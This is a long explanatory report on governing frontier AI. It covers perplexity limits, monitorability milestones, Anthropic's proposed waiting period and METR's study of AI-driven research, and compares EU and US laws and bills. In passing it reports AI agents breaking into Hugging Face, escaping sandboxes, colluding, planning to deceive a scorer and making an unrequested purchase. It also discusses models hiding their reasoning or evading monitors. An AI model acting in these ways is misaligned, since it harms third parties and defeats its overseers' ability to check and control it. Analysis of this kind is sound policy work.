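Two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Mint explains. For example, one company's software might split a file into 250 tokens and another's into 200. If both models give the whole file the same probability, with a total loss of 200, the first company reports a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second reports 1.00. The models are equally good at predicting the file, but only the second would comply with a minimum of 0.90.

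Researchers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for a similar change it made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a concern Mowshowitz raises. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the later models' scores look worse than they should, which accounts for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

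Dividing by characters does not correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will score better on code than an equally capable model overall that was trained mostly on novels. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki lists this first among the difficulties he concedes, but believes companies can find a way around it once they agree to be open.

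The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. This could happen if, say, recent models had learned from more code resembling OpenAI's own, which would lower their scores without making them much better at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out, and says OpenAI admits that the test used little text. A small sample makes small differences less reliable, and small differences will matter most near the floor.

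An inspector could test every company's models on a secret collection of new text. The text would have to be secret because a model that had seen it in training would get a score that overstates its ability. A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer close to the limit could leave some kinds of text that the test relies on out of training, then teach the model the missing skills after the test. A varied test that the developer can't see in advance would make this harder, but the inspector would still need to know what training came after pretraining.

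Mowshowitz thinks it would be enough at first for each company to publish scores for its own series of models, even if the scores can't be compared between companies. Outsiders could then see when a company's progress speeds up. That would be a useful warning sign, but a limit for all companies would require scores on the same scale. The policy lawyer Nathan Calvin strongly suspects, without inside information, that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contains scores for Anthropic's own series. Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a concrete alternative.

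### Monitorability as the condition for going further

Pachocki would keep the limit in place until researchers pass a definite milestone in following and checking what AI systems do. One possibility is a new kind of monitor to replace today's, which read a model's written reasoning. Much of what investigators learned about the July break-in came from such reasoning, so losing it would be serious.

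OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further, and models to become more aware of when somebody is testing or training them. One reason, according to Brockman in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, is that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, which would leave people with fewer steps to check.

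These are general statements from a company that wants other companies to accept a limit, and neither post gives figures for the decline. But the statements fit the results of OpenAI's experiments on how well Astra could control its written reasoning.

Brockman's explanation also gives a reason to limit pretraining in particular. If better pretraining lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, a limit on perplexity would keep it dependent on reasoning that people can read. Developers could still make their systems more capable by letting them reason for longer, but the extra reasoning would leave a record. It is therefore partly an advantage that perplexity doesn't measure gains from written reasoning. The advantage would disappear if developers trained models to reason in a form people can't read, or if the models learned to write misleading accounts of what they were doing,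 so a limit would need rules against penalising models for what their reasoning reveals.

A milestone must also be one that a company can fail. For example, inspectors could secretly set up 100 of 1,000 runs so that the model pursues a forbidden side task, and require the monitors to catch at least 95 of those runs without raising too many false alarms. Even then, a model that recognises the test might behave differently in ordinary use. Developers would also have to repeat the test for each more capable model, because a monitor that works at 0.76 may fail at 0.70. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

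### The number, the inspector and the penalty

OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit. Pachocki's request that companies prepare for models between 0.68 and 0.70 suggests a limit just above that range, but he doesn't say so, and those figures are for OpenAI's private code. Every company will prefer a limit slightly beyond its own best model. OpenAI's newest internal model already scores better than GPT-6.2, so a limit set at that model's score would let rivals catch up with OpenAI but not overtake it.

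Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if they didn't. Altman points to the White House accord, in which leading companies agreed to establish safety standards, as a place to begin discussing perplexity. Those discussions could produce a shared definition, but each company would still be reporting its own score.

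OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting how fast the ability of the most advanced AI could grow each year. It gave no unit for this limit, but perplexity could be used, for instance by allowing companies to lower their scores by no more than 0.03 a year. OpenAI also said in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. The 2026 posts are less specific about inspection and do not repeat the proposal for an international inspectorate.

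Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious developers don't lose ground, and cite OpenAI's September pause as a case in which caution set the company back. Without a penalty for exceeding the limit, developers that comply could also lose ground. A company that secretly exceeded it would gain new abilities while the others waited for better monitors. A law could provide both an inspector and a penalty. Dario Amodei called for legislation on testing and oversight on the same day as the OpenAI statement, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

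## Anthropic's proposed waiting period for AI that improves AI

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that people have time to study the new model. OpenAI's leaders expanded on their plan to limit superintelligence the same day.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

A staff letter of July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to the essay he published on 12 September. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outsiders confirming that they had.

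His position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to advance alignment.

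Amodei proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, while their governments tried to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

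An auditor who arrives just before a release sees only the finished model and whatever documents the company provides. An embedded evaluator could examine the training process as it happens, report incidents, and check whether staff follow the company's stated practices. Access alone is not enough, because OpenAI's own staff had warnings before the July break-in. An evaluator also needs to report to somebody who can stop a run.

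Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

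### Five principles for a law

Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists automated AI research among the four areas he wanted them to test. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a broader law. Diario TI and Mynavi News describe its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

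| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, under a system modelled on bank supervision |
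| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models |
| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match |

Such a law would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Regulators could block a model's training and in-house use, as well as its release, if it posed an unacceptable risk.

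For the last principle, Amodei prefers thresholds of ability to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, such as CAISSI, a government body that already works with Anthropic on evaluations. He doesn't propose specific numbers, though he welcomes OpenAI's perplexity score as a step towards a common measure. The speed limit depends less on measuring ability, because an inspector can count days, but somebody would still have to measure it to decide which models must wait.

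Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei would let companies keep using AI to help develop AI, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thinks that today's models cannot build their successors without people, but that future models may soon be able to. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

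The waiting period would apply to frontier models that are much more capable than their predecessors. During it, a company could use such a model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days. Until 30 May, its engineers could not ask the model to design a better training method or write faster training code for its successor. They could still use it to search the company's network for weaknesses or to help test its own alignment. They could also continue ordinary research with an older model.

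Lawmakers would have to define "much more capable" so that a company couldn't avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger it. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full waiting period would close this loophole. The law would also need to cover versions saved partway through training, which may be nearly as capable as the finished model. It would have to specify whether a rival could use the model for its own AI research once the model was on sale.

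The proposed length seems reasonable for a serious outside investigation. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 78 days. But Business Standard notes that no common method exists for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor. Without one, an agency would have little basis for deciding whether to extend a wait.

### The effect on the pace of development

How much a wait slows a company depends on how long each generation of models takes and how much work the company can do without its newest model. Suppose a generation takes 120 days and all work on the next one stops during the wait. A 60-day wait would then cut the company's output from about 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120) to about 2.0 (365 ÷ 180).

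Researchers would keep working with an older model during the wait. If that made them half as fast, they would do 30 days' worth of work in 60 days, so a 60-day wait would set them back only 30 days.

| Wait | Generations per year if work stops | Generations per year if work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 |

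A fixed wait has a larger effect when development is faster. If AI cut the time to develop a generation to 30 days, a company could produce about 12 generations a year without a wait. If work stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would reduce this to about 4, and a 14-day wait to about 8. This is the strongest argument for the proposal, because the wait would slow a company most when progress was about to become too fast for people to follow.

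But the older models remain available. Once a model that has completed its waiting period can build a successor by itself, the company can keep using it while the newer model waits. The waiting period would then slow full self-improvement without preventing it, and keeping humans involved would require another rule. A company could also respond by making fewer, larger improvements, so the number of generations is only a rough measure of progress.

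### Anthropic's 14-day trial and its delayed training run

Anthropic is trying out a waiting period on its own models. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. This wait is much shorter than the one in the proposed law but covers more models, because the law applies only to large advances. Safety and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

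Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require, and calls the trial an experiment that may grow longer. According to Reuters, he argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but in the example above the delay reduces the number of generations by a tenth at most. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors.

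Anthropic has separately postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay.

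The company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and it is reviewing the data and reinforcement-learning tasks that shape its models' behaviour. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior leads.

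Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, so the January run may start with better methods than a November run would have had. The delay happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier. Moving so many people to new jobs may slow Anthropic's capabilities work more than either measure, if they stay in those jobs.

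### How much AI research AI does

A waiting period can slow progress only to the extent that new models speed up research. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. By the company's index, Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, since an engineer whose code is all written by AI may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

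Other companies make similar claims. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, and Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said in September that his company was seeing early signs of it. Critics were unconvinced by Anthropic's June warning that models might soon build their own successors, Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

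The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

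METR relied largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

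METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. So even if Anthropic stopped using AI in its research altogether, it would still progress slightly faster than it did before October 2025. A 90-day wait would slow Anthropic less than stopping would, because researchers could keep using older models.

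Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow earlier, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that they still use AI mostly as an assistant.

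A developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches found that some of Anthropic's new models got worse at his work during the same period. One customer's experience is weak evidence about the company's research, but it fits METR's caution about well-specified tasks. A model can improve at problems with clear answers without getting better at maintaining a large, messy program.

The evidence that AI will soon do much more is weaker. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. In his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster progress, measured this imprecisely, cannot support such a specific date.

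Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but as a result lawmakers would have to decide on a speed limit without seeing the best evidence for one.

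Anthropic has been less candid in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the private version of the report that a figure above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

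The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and the company's remaining commitments to delay depend on that threshold. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document published the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Both statements can be true, since the document was about a single model and the company was telling investors where the research is heading.

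### Whether outsiders could check the wait

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. But the prospectus can't show whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

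Checking what happens during the 14 days is even harder, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Suppose a new model finds and fixes a faulty reward that is teaching agents to cheat. The fix makes the next model more honest, but probably also better at its job. A strict rule would forbid useful repairs like this one, but a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work if the rule were loose.

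Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei does not say anyone is checking the current trial or recording which jobs use the new model. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by logging the purpose of every such job and letting embedded evaluators inspect a sample. Some cases would still be unclear, but a large research project would be hard to hide.

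This depends on the evaluators having the access Amodei promised. He says Anthropic has begun working with them, separately from METR's study of its research. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praises the commitments but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. The records an evaluator would need to enforce a wait are among the most sensitive, since they show how the company builds its next model.

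### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with Amodei's rules, so the rules would let the existing leaders shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised billions can afford testing, evaluators and waiting more easily than a challenger can.

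Amodei answered this charge in August, before he proposed the waiting period. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies that have low revenue or spend little on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

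His reply is convincing for companies well behind the frontier, which could catch up while the leaders wait. It is less convincing for a challenger that has nearly caught up, because that company would suddenly face the same costs as its larger rivals with less money to pay them. The wait is probably fairer than the testing rules, since it delays every company by the same number of days, though a challenger short of cash might find 90 days harder to survive. A law could reduce the burden on challengers by funding their tests with a levy on the largest companies.

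Le Pogam also objects that Amodei gives a regulator power over AI companies without explaining who would control the regulator. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, which would at least give a company grounds to challenge the decision. The power to extend a wait needs similar limits, or an agency could keep extending the 90 days until the wait became a ban, without having to justify one.

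### Whether the plan is strict enough

Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He writes that the leading companies already test their models and bring in third parties, so requiring this changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk assessments that a determined company couldn't game. He thinks Anthropic has shown that it will write one safety document to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

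Amodei's plan partly answers this criticism because it would give regulators the power to block a model. They would still have to decide when the evidence is bad enough to block one, and he gives no thresholds. The waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it applies even if no test finds a problem.

Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with Amodei's belief that companies can build advanced AI safely. He sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out if that belief were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might get ahead would not apply to such a pause, so to oppose it he would have to rely on AI's benefits and his confidence in safety work.

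Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary measures are not enough. One company that ignores them could endanger the public, so he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. For example, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic's trial does not require Google to wait before using them in its research.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essay. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after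 the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI argues that the company's lobbying still aims for minimal oversight, despite the proposals in its essays. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period in his November essay, so there is no legal text to judge yet.

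## What existing laws require of the most capable models

No law in force in the European Union or the United States limits how capable an AI model may be, so Dario Amodei's five principles would need new legislation. Existing laws require developers to assess dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors. Only the EU's law lets officials order a model off the market. Bills in the US Congress would go further, but none had passed by early December 2026.

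### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add others. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or realising that a training run will cross it. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. More capable models require more of this work, but the Act does not forbid building them.

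A voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in every such model: loss of control, harmful manipulation, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is closer to the UN panel's broad definition than to the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The code also asks companies to consider a model's tendencies and affordances, such as its access to tools, as well as its capabilities. One of the listed tendencies is colluding with other AI systems, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

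The code also comes close to limiting models' abilities. A company that signs must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, decide in advance which levels it will accept, and not go ahead with developing or releasing a model that exceeds them. The code doesn't set a common limit, because each company chooses its own levels, as it does in its safety policy, but it lets officials hold a company to the levels it chose.

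Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recall could not retrieve parameters that people had already downloaded, and the company could still sell the model outside the EU. The Act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the July break-in, so the Act might not have covered it.

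### SB 1047 and the shutdown requirement that California rejected

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

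Open-source developers worried about the shutdown requirement because they cannot switch off copies that other people run, and Wiener narrowed it. Even the original requirement would probably have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop its agents once it had found them, but finding them took eight days from the start of the attack.

The bill's supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. They saw it as basic precautions for companies that could easily afford them, and the physicist Max Tegmark compared it to requiring drug companies to run clinical trials before selling a drug. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several members of Congress. Critics said the bill was vaguely worded and would strengthen the largest companies. Ng wanted lawmakers to target specific harms, such as deepfake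 pornography.

The charge about large companies was fairly weak, since a start-up had nothing to comply with unless it spent over $100 million training a model or over $10 million fine-tuning one the bill already covered. The charge of vagueness was stronger. An early draft required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which Wiener softened to "reasonable care". Supporters pointed out that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law. But nobody had agreed on which tests a careful developer should run or what results would be bad enough to justify withholding a model, and companies' policies still differ on this.

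Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could create a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. These are real weaknesses of a computing threshold, and they are reasons to regulate some smaller models too, but not obviously reasons to leave the largest ones alone. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

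### The state laws now in force or about to start

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

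| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the parameters | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
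| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
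| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

A safety framework is much the same as the company policies on dangerous abilities, and the state laws require a company to follow the one it publishes. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold and it releases one anyway, California can fine it. The developer may still rewrite its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. So in February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing the new policy with an explanation.

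The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Members of the public cannot sue either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns.

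Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its framework, and the developer must keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards. An auditor can catch a company that skips tests it promised to run, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year while building ever more capable models.

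In 2026 California also passed SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify developers' safety measures, and AB 1405, which concerns auditors of AI systems. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such verification organisations would be feasible (DLA Piper, 2026). These measures could make later audits more trustworthy, but they don't limit what a model can do.

The states also differ on how soon developers must report an incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York allow 72 hours and California 15 days. In Illinois the period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident happened, so a developer that doesn't notice what its agents are doing can't miss the deadline. The developer has only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

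It is doubtful that California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents planned to deceive an automated scorer during a hacking test, and it is debatable whether that qualifies.

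Despite the gaps, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because no leading developer would keep its models out of all of them. Even one large state's requirement can affect companies everywhere, and SB 1047's release rule probably would have done so if Newsom had signed the bill.

### Approval before training or release

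An approval system would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Bengio, Hinton and others proposed something like this in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy in important roles, and halt development if worrying abilities appeared. The burden would be on developers to show that their plans were safe.

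Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American courts would allow this. They would have officials approve three separate steps: training a model, publishing its parameters, and selling access to it through a programming interface. They take ideas from three existing regulators:

- The Federal Aviation Administration first certifies an aircraft's design and then gives separate approval to manufacture copies of it.
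- The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after it goes on sale, so that problems are less likely to surprise anyone late in the process.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and insists on features that prevent accidents. For AI, these might include cutting a system off from outside networks and stopping anyone from copying out its parameters.

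The nuclear example fits the incidents of 2026 best, because OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, before an approval system for products would have applied. If OpenAI had needed the equivalent of a building permit, an official would have asked how it isolated its sandboxes before letting it put agents in them.

A company might sue, arguing that such a rule violates its right to free speech under the First Amendment of the US Constitution. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged a requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that software could be a form of speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters, which are numbers that control what a computer does. They expect courts to accept an approval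 system with proper procedures even if some protection applies. They think a law classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher also conclude that an agency could not create an approval system by itself, because courts now expect Congress to authorise decisions of this importance. Even with that authority, the agency would still have to propose each rule, collect comments and answer them. They regard the slowness of this process as the largest obstacle.

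Approvals would also take time. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn. If an agency had taken 90 days to review each one, the last would have reached customers in February, and people who needed the models for medical research or for repairing software would have had to wait. An agency could reduce the delays by reviewing only large increases in ability, but it would again face the problem of measuring them. The system is also meant to cause some delay. People lose the most from waiting when the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can know that beforehand.

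Officials may not know enough to judge the applications. The people who best understand how to test these models mostly work for the companies that build them, which pay more than governments do, and even they can't yet say what evidence would prove a very capable model safe. An agency that approved models based on weak tests would give them an official endorsement they hadn't earned, while refusing everything it didn't understand would create a ban that nobody had voted on.

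The shortage of experts also increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Officials who depend on companies for information, and who may want to work for them later, can start to see problems from the companies' side. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has objected to AI executives helping to write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would rather make companies pay for the damage their agents do. Liability doesn't require anyone to judge in advance which models are dangerous, but it applies only after the damage is done, and a company can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Liability and regulation can be combined, and Hawley has also proposed federal testing.

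### Bills in Congress

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or parameters on request. They could not deploy a model without taking part, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they were in violation.

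The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as a ban on deploying a model until it meets such criteria. A developer that cooperated with the programme and got a terrible result would receive a report on the risks and could then release the model. The bill would give Congress evidence. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

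The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any system that acts beyond the scope its operators intended. The unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent would qualify. That breadth is sensible for collecting data, because small failures can be early signs of larger ones, but the definition would be a poor trigger for shutting a model down.

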